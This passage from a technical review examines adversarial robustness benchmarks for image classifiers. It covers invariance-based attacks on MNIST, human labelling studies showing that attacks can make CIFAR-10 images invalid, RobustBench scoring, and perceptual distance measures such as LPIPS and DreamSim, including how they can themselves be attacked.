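When a change inside the bound alters the correct label, a certificate that the model's output stays the same proves that the model mislabels the altered image. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, an attacker can alter the correct label of 88% of test digits with changes of at most 0.4. The certificate covers 87% of test digits, so at least 75% are both certified and alterable in this way. The model's true accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 25%. Certifying more digits at 0.4 would lower this limit.

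### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that a model this insensitive does well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with an artificial task in which the class z is either −1 or 1 and the input has three kinds of feature:

- x₁ = z/2, which alone determines the correct label;
- x₂, which is either z or −z;
- many further features that each carry a very weak trace of z.

Among all the inputs that people could label, x₂ equals z only slightly more than half the time. Dataset creators, however, remove unusual cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. In the cleaned data, x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2 for some small α, which is about 99% when α is 0.02.

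An ordinary classifier trained on these data uses all the features, and tiny changes to the many weak ones can mislead it. A classifier that uses only x₂ is far more robust by the usual measure. It keeps its 99% accuracy on the dataset at every L∞ threshold below 1, because an attacker has to move x₂ by at least 1 to change its sign. But moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the correct label, so at a threshold of 0.99 an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input it had classified correctly.

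A similar feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than one half. It is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects it. The test set comes from the same cleaned source as the training set, so relying on such features doesn't lower a model's test accuracy.

If the problem is an accidental regularity, more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the adversarial noise. This made the networks less robust at large thresholds, which is the desired effect because robustness at those thresholds requires wrong answers. Their labels also matched people's more often on the relabelled digits. Networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network, though. The rotations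 and shifts also resemble the ones used to construct the attack, so the improvement may be smaller for label changes made in other ways.

### Training on both kinds of example

Another option is to train the model on digits altered so that their correct label changes. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues generated 500 such digits with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. The researchers tested their networks on the handmade examples from the earlier study. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

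| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD at 0.3 | Digits with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then changed labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's own labels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 28.0% on changed digits, and the ordinary network's fell to 7.9% on unaltered digits, no better than guessing.

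Training on both kinds of attack together gave the best compromise. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the resulting network has the highest average accuracy if between 43% and 90% of the attacks change the correct label. Its advantage is clearer if the attacker can choose whichever kind works better. Its accuracy against that kind is 71.0%, compared with 57.9% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. However, it was less accurate than the ordinary network on changed labels and less accurate than the adversarially trained network against PGD.

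Some conflict is likely in this set-up because some of the added examples may lie inside the ball where PGD training teaches the network to predict the original label. The experiment used one small network whose accuracy fluctuated during training, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Photographs

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used an adversarially trained network to find changes to natural photographs that would alter what people see. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 30 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and random noise with a norm of up to 30 leaves people's judgments stable. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

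With perturbations of size 30, about 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the new category, within the same limit, had no such effect, and neither did perturbations from an ordinarily trained network. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short exposure probably doesn't explain the result. The 60% figure is better evidence that labels changed, because the 90% includes guesses by participants who could no longer recognise anything but still had to pick a category.

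The adversarially trained network also changed its answers on these pictures, and needed only about half the perturbation that people did. A robustness test with a radius of 30 would therefore count as errors many answers that most people also gave. But the network's training threshold was only 3, a tenth of the size at which Gaziv and colleagues obtained the strong effects.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for the reverse, images that a model still classifies correctly after people can no longer recognise them. His attack keeps the original label but forces the perturbation to exceed a minimum size. On CIFAR-10, the model stayed at 100% accuracy up to an L2 size of 16. In a pilot with five people, human accuracy was 88% at a size of 2.5, 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, though the last figure rests on only 12 judgments. The attack also succeeded every time against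 an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy.

These pictures show that a model can be insensitive to very large changes, but they are weak evidence about label changes inside a bound. For the largest changes, participants mostly said they could not tell what the picture showed, so it had no new class. Random noise of the same size also made the images unrecognisable. Undefended networks fail in the same way, so norm-bounded training can't be the main cause of the failure.

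### Whether the radii are too large

The strongest results against norm bounds come from MNIST, where the thresholds are about ten times the usual one for colour photographs. With a threshold of 0.4, an attacker can raise blank paper from 0 to 0.4 and lower ink from 1 to 0.6. This leaves a fifth of the original contrast, so it is unsurprising that one digit can pass for another. Jacobsen and colleagues themselves call MNIST a poor choice for most research on adversarial examples.

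They and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because testing for excessive robustness requires a model that has it, and MNIST was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at large radii. The thresholds also came from other work. The standard value for MNIST was 0.3, and other researchers had published the certificate for 0.4. The objection therefore doesn't rescue the claims made for MNIST models, but it limits what one can infer about other data.

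The next table compares the perturbation sizes in the experiments on photographs with the largest L2 or L∞ size that the 8/255 limit allows.

| Experiment | Size | Largest size under 8/255 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.1 | 0.031 | 3.2 |
| Sharif and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 6 | 1.74 | 3.5 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ImageNet | L2 30 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Borji, CIFAR-10 | L2 16 | 1.74 | 9.2 |

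All of them lie well outside the usual limit of 8/255. Within that limit, label changes are probably confined to images that were already close to another class, and none of these experiments measured how common such images are.

The margin before a perturbation can change the correct label is not wide. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Other researchers have convincingly changed images from one class to another at 32/255, a bound that some CIFAR-10 defences aim to withstand. Enlarging the allowed set to include more harmless changes can therefore also include changes that alter the label. The unnoticed patch that turned a cat into a lynx needed a threshold of at least 20/255, and at about 25/255 the participants of Sharif and colleagues gave the original label to barely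 a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures designed to mislead them.

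## What benchmark scores mean when some test images no longer fit their labels

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated how often an attack within the usual threshold of 8/255 makes a CIFAR-10 photograph unrecognisable as its original class. They wanted to know why the best scores on RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard, were still only just above 70%.

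### How RobustBench scores a model

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up the leaderboard because the field already had more than 3,000 papers and it was often unclear which defences worked. Models are ranked by robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ threshold of 8/255, the evaluators attack the test photographs with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

- PGD with step sizes that adjust automatically, aimed at the usual training loss;
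- the same method aimed at a loss that compares the model's scores for different classes and is unaffected by rescaling them;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images where all previous attacks failed, and the model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack also counts as an error, because the allowed set includes a perturbation of zero.

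Nobody inspects the attacked images to check that their labels still fit. Croce and colleagues keep the original labels because the usual thresholds on perturbation size were chosen so that "the true label should stay the same". If an attack does change an image's true class, a model that recognises the new class loses credit, while a model that still predicts the original label keeps it. Wan and Yang still relied on the same assumption in 2026.

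### Scaling laws that level off

Bartoldson and colleagues first asked whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. They carried out more than 230 training runs, using networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and mostly 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains, which they estimated at 0.48. They converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

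accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With L = 0.48, this gives 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that they report.

The plateau is less certain than this calculation suggests. An alternative formula, which better describes overfitting to poor synthetic data, puts E at 0.52, and the same line then gives about 87%. With synthetic images from one of the best generators they had, the main formula levels off at about 84%. These accuracies are against 40-step PGD and tend to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. The extrapolation is also very long, since their best network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and they estimate that human performance would require about 10³⁰.

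A plateau could have causes other than bad labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that uncertainty about the labels of unaltered inputs limits robust accuracy. With ten classes, the unavoidable error under attack is at least 10/9 of the unavoidable error without an attack. For example, if the best possible classifier mislabelled 3% of clean photographs, robust accuracy could not exceed 96.7%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Slow progress at the top of the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of invalid images, and finding them requires looking at the images.

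### The 2,629 images the best network got wrong

The scaling laws helped Bartoldson and colleagues train a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous record of 71.07%. It failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It got about 632 of these wrong even without an attack, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%.

Three members of the research team assigned each of the 2,629 attacked images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled these images, and the three people later labelled the clean versions.

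An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. A single unsure answer was not enough, because someone guessing among ten classes is sometimes right. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, about 284, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, such as "dog" for an image of a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive and the rest ambiguous, because no object was clearly visible in the rest.

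The clean versions of the deceptive images printed in the paper look quite different and are much easier to recognise. This suggests the attack can change the apparent class even of photographs that were not originally borderline, though the team chose which examples to print.

Bartoldson and colleagues then removed the 727 images from the benchmark and calculated new scores.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
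|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimate for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

They conclude that existing attacks produce images that neither people nor models can be expected to classify correctly, and that attacks should be redesigned to produce only valid images.

### How much of the human shortfall the attack explains

The estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody tested. The average person correctly labelled about 1,675 (64%) of the 2,629 images that were tested, which gives a total of 7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046 out of 10,000. If people mislabelled 2% of the untested images, the estimate would fall to 89.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the 90.46% figure as an upper bound.

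The three people also made mistakes on the clean photographs, so the attack cannot be responsible for the entire shortfall of 9.5 points. The paper says that average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, which could mean two things:

- If it means 25 percentage points, people were right on about 89% of the clean versions. The attack then explains about 657 of their 954 errors, or 69%.
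- If it means a quarter of their clean accuracy, they were right on about 85% of the clean versions, and the attack explains about 558 errors, or 58%.

Either way, the attack accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 points. The rest comes from photographs that people found hard even before the attack. Such photographs are probably overrepresented among the 2,629, because that set includes the network's ordinary mistakes.

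This leaves several possible answers to how many test images the attack spoils.

| What is counted | Share of the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Estimated human errors on attacked images | 9.5% |
| The part of those errors that the attack explains | 5.6–6.6% |
| Images judged invalid | 7.3% |
| Deceptive images | 2.8% |

LLNL, the US national laboratory where the team works, says the original label no longer fits 10% of the attacked data. That is the first figure, rounded up, and it includes errors that people also made without an attack. The 2.8% is the hardest to dismiss, because the network and most of the judges are unlikely to choose the same wrong class by accident. Even so, some of these photographs may have had doubtful labels before the attack.

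The judges are another weakness. Three colleagues who know the project are not a representative sample, and Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that the study was small. GPT-4's vote also depends on the prompt. In a trial on some of the images, a prompt that mentioned possible attacks raised its accuracy by about 5%. The prompt can therefore change how many images count as valid, because an image that one person labels correctly but with low confidence is valid only if GPT-4 agrees.

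*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some independent support. It describes attacks within 8/255 that turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain. People who saw these pictures at a lecture agreed with the new labels. However, they chose from a short list of classes, and there were too few pictures to estimate how often this happens.

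### What the rescored figures leave out

The rescoring can only raise the network's score, because it removes 727 of the network's failures and keeps all 7,371 of its successes. Some of those successes may also be invalid, but inspecting only the failures cannot reveal them. They would be invariance-based errors like the ones Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.

The rise in the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46% also comes partly from how images were selected for removal, since an image was removed only if the judges had mostly failed to recognise it. The published figures imply that the average person was right on about 14% of the removed images, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Removing the images that people get wrong would raise their average even if all their mistakes were careless.

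Dropping a photograph altogether also has a drawback, because it removes valid tests from the benchmark. Even if AutoAttack can make a horse look like a dog, countless smaller or different changes within 8/255 leave it looking like a horse, and a model should withstand them. An attack that avoided invalid images would solve this, but it would need a way to check whether images are valid while it searches.

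The problem may affect training as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the weaker PGD attack used in training. They give only this one example, so it's unclear how often adversarial training teaches a model a wrong label at 8/255.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leaderboard listed its score as 73.71%, not the rescored 79.49%, with no note about removing invalid images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category, none newer than 2024.

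It isn't clear whether any other norm-bounded benchmark has adopted the proposal, but some evaluations do related checks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) filters noisy and unusual pictures out of a very large test set before the attack, so it can't catch images that the attack makes invalid. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled samples of images altered with geometric masks, with 25 images per difficulty level, and were right more than 93% of the time at every level. This tested whether the attack as a whole was fair and did not involve removing individual images.

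Identifying invalid images takes a lot of human labor, and the work must be repeated for each model because AutoAttack produces different images for each one. To judge a single network, three people each labeled 2,629 attacked images and their clean versions.

### The case for a fixed norm and radius

Supporters of norm bounds can reply that a shared test with known flaws is better than many tests that can't be compared. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) say in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that the norm-bound convention enables "reproducible comparisons across attacks and models", even though closeness under a norm is not the same as looking similar.

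Past evaluations support this reply. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. One defence's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when Square Attack was repeated from 30 random starting points. Because the allowed set was the same in each test, everyone could agree that the defence had failed.

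An exact set also allows proofs. One small network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, while a certificate guarantees at least 32.24%. No future attack within 8/255 can therefore lower its score by more than 0.4 points. (The network is of little practical use, with an accuracy of only 44.73% on clean images.)

Exactly defined sets of allowed perturbations can reveal faults in an attack. Shirian and colleagues gave attackers a fixed L1 budget, then also limited the change to each pixel value. Every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so the extra limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger. Yet on one ImageNet model, adding a per-pixel limit of 4/255 raised an attack's success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. Without that limit, the attack must have missed successful perturbations that were available to it. Nobody could draw this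 conclusion if the only rule were that the image must still look natural.

These are good reasons to define the allowed set precisely, but a precise set doesn't have to be a norm ball. The rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tested also have exact limits, and anyone can rerun their 775 combinations. Croce and colleagues accept that more than one test is useful. Their RobustBench already has separate leaderboards for common image corruptions such as noise and blur, and they warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

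### Rankings and the distance from human performance

Invalid images have little effect on the ranking of similar models if each model loses about the same number of points to them. This is plausible for the leading networks on RobustBench, which are mostly large WideResNets trained on synthetic images by related methods. The previous record holder, at 71.07%, would tie with the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after rescoring only if about 10.6% of its test images were invalid, compared with 7.3% for theirs. A half-point lead is much less secure. Bartoldson and colleagues counted invalid images for only one network, so how much the invalid share varies between networks is unknown.

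At the top of the leaderboard, the choice of attack currently matters more than images that no longer fit their labels. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, and Bunzel names it the most robust model based on that score. An attack adapted to the modification lowers the score to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second.

Comparisons between strong and weak models are probably still valid too. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with an ordinarily trained network did not mislead people, so a weak model probably loses few points to invalid images. A strong model loses more, so its true lead is larger than its measured lead. AutoAttack barely separates models that had no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushed the accuracy of nearly all such models below 0.1.

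Rankings will become less meaningful if scores rise far enough. The 727 invalid images lie within 8/255 of their originals whichever model is tested. A model with a true robust accuracy above 92.7% would have to give the original label to at least one of them, and above about 97.2% it would have to contradict most of the judges on at least one deceptive image. Current scores are well below both levels. The best network failed on 1,902 valid images, so it could still gain 19 points without being rewarded for wrong answers. However, it is impossible to tell from a higher score alone whether the gain came from those valid images.

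The human study gives good reason to reject the assumption that people would score 100%, so a network's score of 73.71% does not imply a gap of 26 points from human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human level than previously thought. But by their own estimates, removing the invalid images does not narrow the gap between the network and people, because it raises both scores by about the same amount. The gap is 16.8 points on all images and 17.0 points without the invalid ones.

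Neither gap measures how much more robust people are than the network. The human estimate counts the network's 7,371 correct answers as correct for people too, then adds the images that people recognised among the network's failures. It therefore can't be lower than the network's score, even though people might make errors on some of those 7,371 images. AutoAttack also generated every perturbation to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy much further.

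## Measuring distance by perceived similarity instead of pixels

Another remedy keeps the constraint d(x, x₀) ≤ ε but changes what d measures. Researchers design or train perceptual distances to follow human judgements of similarity, so a threshold on such a distance might allow roughly the changes that people overlook. The lemma of Tramèr and colleagues rules out an easy way to find a distance that matches the correct labels perfectly, but it does not rule out a useful approximation.

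### From SSIM to LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two pictures through a small sliding window. At each position it scores how well they agree in average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark, then multiplies the three scores. SSIM is the average of these products over all positions. It equals 1 for identical pictures, so 1 − SSIM serves as a distance. Slightly brightening a photograph affects only the brightness score, and the distance stays small.

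SSIM doesn't help with the striped picture, though, because erasing the bird still counts as a smaller change than shifting the picture by one pixel. The shift inverts the pattern in nearly every window, which brings the distance, 1 − SSIM, close to its maximum of 2. Painting over the bird affects at most 256 of the 8,836 windows of 7 by 7 pixels, which keeps the distance below 0.06.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the two pictures. With AlexNet, the calculation works as follows:

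- Run each picture through the network and record the outputs of the first five layers.
- At each position in a layer, treat the outputs of all channels as a vector and scale it to length 1.
- Divide each layer by √(wh), where w and h are its width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
- Join the results into one long vector, φ(x).

The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one between the two vectors:

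d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but the unweighted version is a good substitute. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ have a squared difference of 2(1 − cos θ), so d² is the sum of the five layers' averages of this quantity. A distance of 0.5 means that cos θ averages 0.975.

### A threat model built on LPIPS

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi start from an ideal threat model that allows every change people can't see. Since nobody can compute the true perceptual distance, they replace it with LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. An attack on a classifier f succeeds if

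f(x̃) ≠ y and ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

A threat model based on perceived similarity ideally includes only changes that people would not notice. It therefore excludes a visible sticker, even one that leaves the image's correct label unchanged, so a defender who worries about stickers needs another threat model.

Attacks are harder to compute than under a pixel norm. The first of the two that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, perceptual PGD, looks for the step δ that raises the loss most while φ moves by at most η. With g as the gradient of the loss and J as the matrix of derivatives of φ, the best step is approximately

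δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ enlarges the step in directions to which φ hardly responds. Inverting the matrix would take too long, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of a standard iterative method. The other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

maximise L(x̃) − λ max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

It starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by 10 whenever the result lies outside the bound.

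Both attacks finish by projecting the image back into the allowed set, a step that has an exact formula under L∞ but not under LPIPS. One approximation moves the attacked image back along a straight line towards the original, and another uses Newton's method to look for an allowed point closer to the attacked image. On the same trained network, perceptual PGD left accuracy at 45.2% with the straight line and 28.7% with Newton's method. Robust accuracy measured under LPIPS therefore depends on how the projection is approximated.

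### How visible the attacks are

Laidlaw and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk a photograph and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, and the table gives the same figure for attacked pairs.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
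|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise (2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG encoding | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warps | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS up to 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack (same limits) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

They then compared these shares with the average LPIPS distance for each attack. With AlexNet the correlation was 0.94, the highest among the networks they tried. Even LPIPS with an untrained network matched people's judgments better than L2 did.

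This is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of attack on roughly one scale, which pixel norms fail to do. But it is a correlation between averages, which hide how far LPIPS is off on individual pictures. The last two rows of the table also show that, with the same limit of 0.5, people noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as perceptual PGD. Some of this difference may be because perceptual PGD didn't use its full allowance. If both attacks did, then changes of equal LPIPS distance can differ considerably in how noticeable they are.

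### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training uses the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues with an LPIPS ball as the allowed set. φ can come from a separate network such as AlexNet or from the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at the medium strengths above.

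| Training | Unaltered | All five | Warps | Recolouring | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Lagrangian perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own network | 72.6 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 2.4 |
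| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 1.6 |

The "All five" score is the share of images on which a model withstands every attack. The perceptually trained networks at least doubled the best score of the norm-trained ones without training on any of these attacks. Nearly all of their gain over L2 training came from better resistance to warps and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, where there was no JPEG attack, the best perceptually trained network withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 1.0% after L∞ training and 4.0% after L2 training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, about 13 to 15 points lower than that of the norm-trained networks.

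The advantage of perceptual training over L2 training is smaller than it first appears. Laidlaw and colleagues report each model's average accuracy against "unseen" attacks, which on ImageNet-100 is 46.4% for perceptual training and 31.5% for L2 training. But the L2 average includes the Lagrangian perceptual attack, where every model scores close to zero, and the perceptual average doesn't. Over the same five attacks, perceptual training averages 46.4% and L2 training averages 39.5%.

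The training attack also skips the projection to save time, so some training images exceed the stated bound. Adding the projection on CIFAR-10 lowered the share of images that withstood all four attacks from 21.9% to 5.8% for the network that used its own φ. The researchers explain that skipping the projection amounts to training with a larger bound, and a smaller bound without projection did give similar results. The size of the allowed set therefore matters a great deal, as well as its shape, but size probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On ImageNet-100, the network trained with AlexNet's φ withstood all five attacks about twice as often as the L2-trained one and was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images.

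The last column of the ImageNet-100 table shows that these networks were only about 2% accurate against the strongest attack in the threat model they were trained for. By comparison, the L∞-trained network was 55.7% accurate against attacks within the L∞ bound used in its training.

### Why Sen and colleagues found the opposite

In the experiment with 42 observers and ten directions, Sen and colleagues also scored SSIM and a network distance, which compares the 2,048 outputs of the last hidden layer of Inception V3. The table gives the condition number κ for the participants who noticed a change, where 1 is a perfect match.

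| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Last hidden layer, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |

By this measure, SSIM and the network distance did far worse than L2 and L∞. L1 did even worse than the network distance, with a κ above 46,000 on every photograph, and worse than SSIM on the panda and the cat.

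The choice of layers explains part of the conflict with the correlation of 0.94. The last hidden layer mostly keeps what the network needs to classify the object, so an attack on that network necessarily changes it. For the macaw image, just-noticeable PGD noise was at a distance of 13.6 from the original in this layer, while just-noticeable changes to 288 scattered red values were at a distance of only 1.8. Sen and colleagues had made the PGD noise to fool the same network, Inception V3. LPIPS uses several layers, including early ones that still respond to fine detail, and the AlexNet in the visibility study was not the network under attack.

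The directions also differ. The ratio of 13.6 to 1.8 is under 8, so most of the 683 must come from elsewhere, very probably from the two directions that change a single red value. Such a change barely affects a score computed over the whole picture. In SSIM, for example, one pixel lies in at most 49 of the 85,849 windows in a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. None of the seven attacks in the visibility study changed only a single pixel.

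κ depends only on the two most extreme directions, while a correlation reflects the general trend, so a distance can correlate well overall and still be badly wrong in one direction. The worst case matters more for a security threshold because the attacker chooses the direction. The correlation better indicates whether typical attacks of different kinds are comparable. Sen and colleagues didn't test LPIPS, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't calculate κ, so neither result refutes the other.

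### Asking people during the attack

An attacker can ask people to judge similarity and so avoid choosing a distance measure. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used an evolutionary search that needs only a selection of the best candidates. In each round, the program draws a set of altered pictures at random and blacks out those the classifier still labels as before. A person picks the ones most like the original, and the program shifts the distribution it draws from towards them. In some runs the person chose 5 pictures out of 20 for three rounds, and in others 2 out of 4 for up to 180 rounds.

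The method would be of little use if people disagreed about similarity. Salamati and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the five closest pictures for each of ten originals. On average, a person's selection differed from the group's by 0.73 pictures, and the selection by L1 distance differed by 1.18. People were therefore fairly consistent, though L1 distance agreed with the group only somewhat less than individuals did.

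They also attacked MNIST networks trained to be robust under L∞. At a training threshold of 0.1, the one-step gradient-sign attack succeeded on 10% of digits and the evolutionary search on 73.3%. At 0.2 the rates were 36.7% and 83.3%. The comparison is uneven because the gradient-sign attack is weak and had to stay within the threshold, whereas the search had no size limit and any misclassified digit that people could still read counted as a success. The search results are evidence about changes that preserve the label, which may be quite visible.

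*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) uses perceptual distances to score attacks that combine noise with small warps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against the combination, L∞ noise of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale reduced accuracy to 36.1%, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.0028. Also allowing each pixel to move by up to 0.4 pixels reduced accuracy to 22.8% and the LPIPS distance to 0.0026. The combined attack was also closer to the original by SSIM. A noise-only threat model therefore excludes attacks that are both stronger and, by these two measures, less visible. Jordan and colleagues ran no test with observers, so the claim about visibility depends on how well the two distances match human perception.

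### Attacking the distance itself

An obvious objection to LPIPS is that it relies on a neural network, which small perturbations can mislead. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested this on 12,227 image triplets from BAPPS, a dataset of human similarity judgements. For each triplet, all the human raters had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer image until the metric ranked it as further away. Their PGD noise changed each pixel value by at most about 4 levels out of 255.

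| Distance | Agrees with people | Judgements flipped by PGD | Judgements flipped by one pixel | Still agrees after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

The flipped shares are fractions of the cases where the distance had agreed with people before the attack. LPIPS was among the most accurate distances on unaltered pictures, but under PGD it did far worse than plain L2. DISTS, which compares structure and texture in a network's layers, was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and slightly more resistant to PGD than L2, so learned distances are not always more fragile than pixel norms. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the perturbations were imperceptible but didn't test this with observers.

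An attacker can mislead a perceptual distance without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu designed warps and noise to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, and the same pictures also flipped between 10% and 43% of the correct judgements of 18 other distances.

DreamSim, a more recent distance, is just as vulnerable to attack. It combines the outputs of three large image networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) and computes the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their combined outputs. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, another dataset of human similarity judgments. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS comparisons. After a perturbation of L2 size 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, and at size 2 it fell to 0.9%. The 8/255 limit allows an L2 size of up to 12.2 on a photograph of 224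 by 224 pixels.

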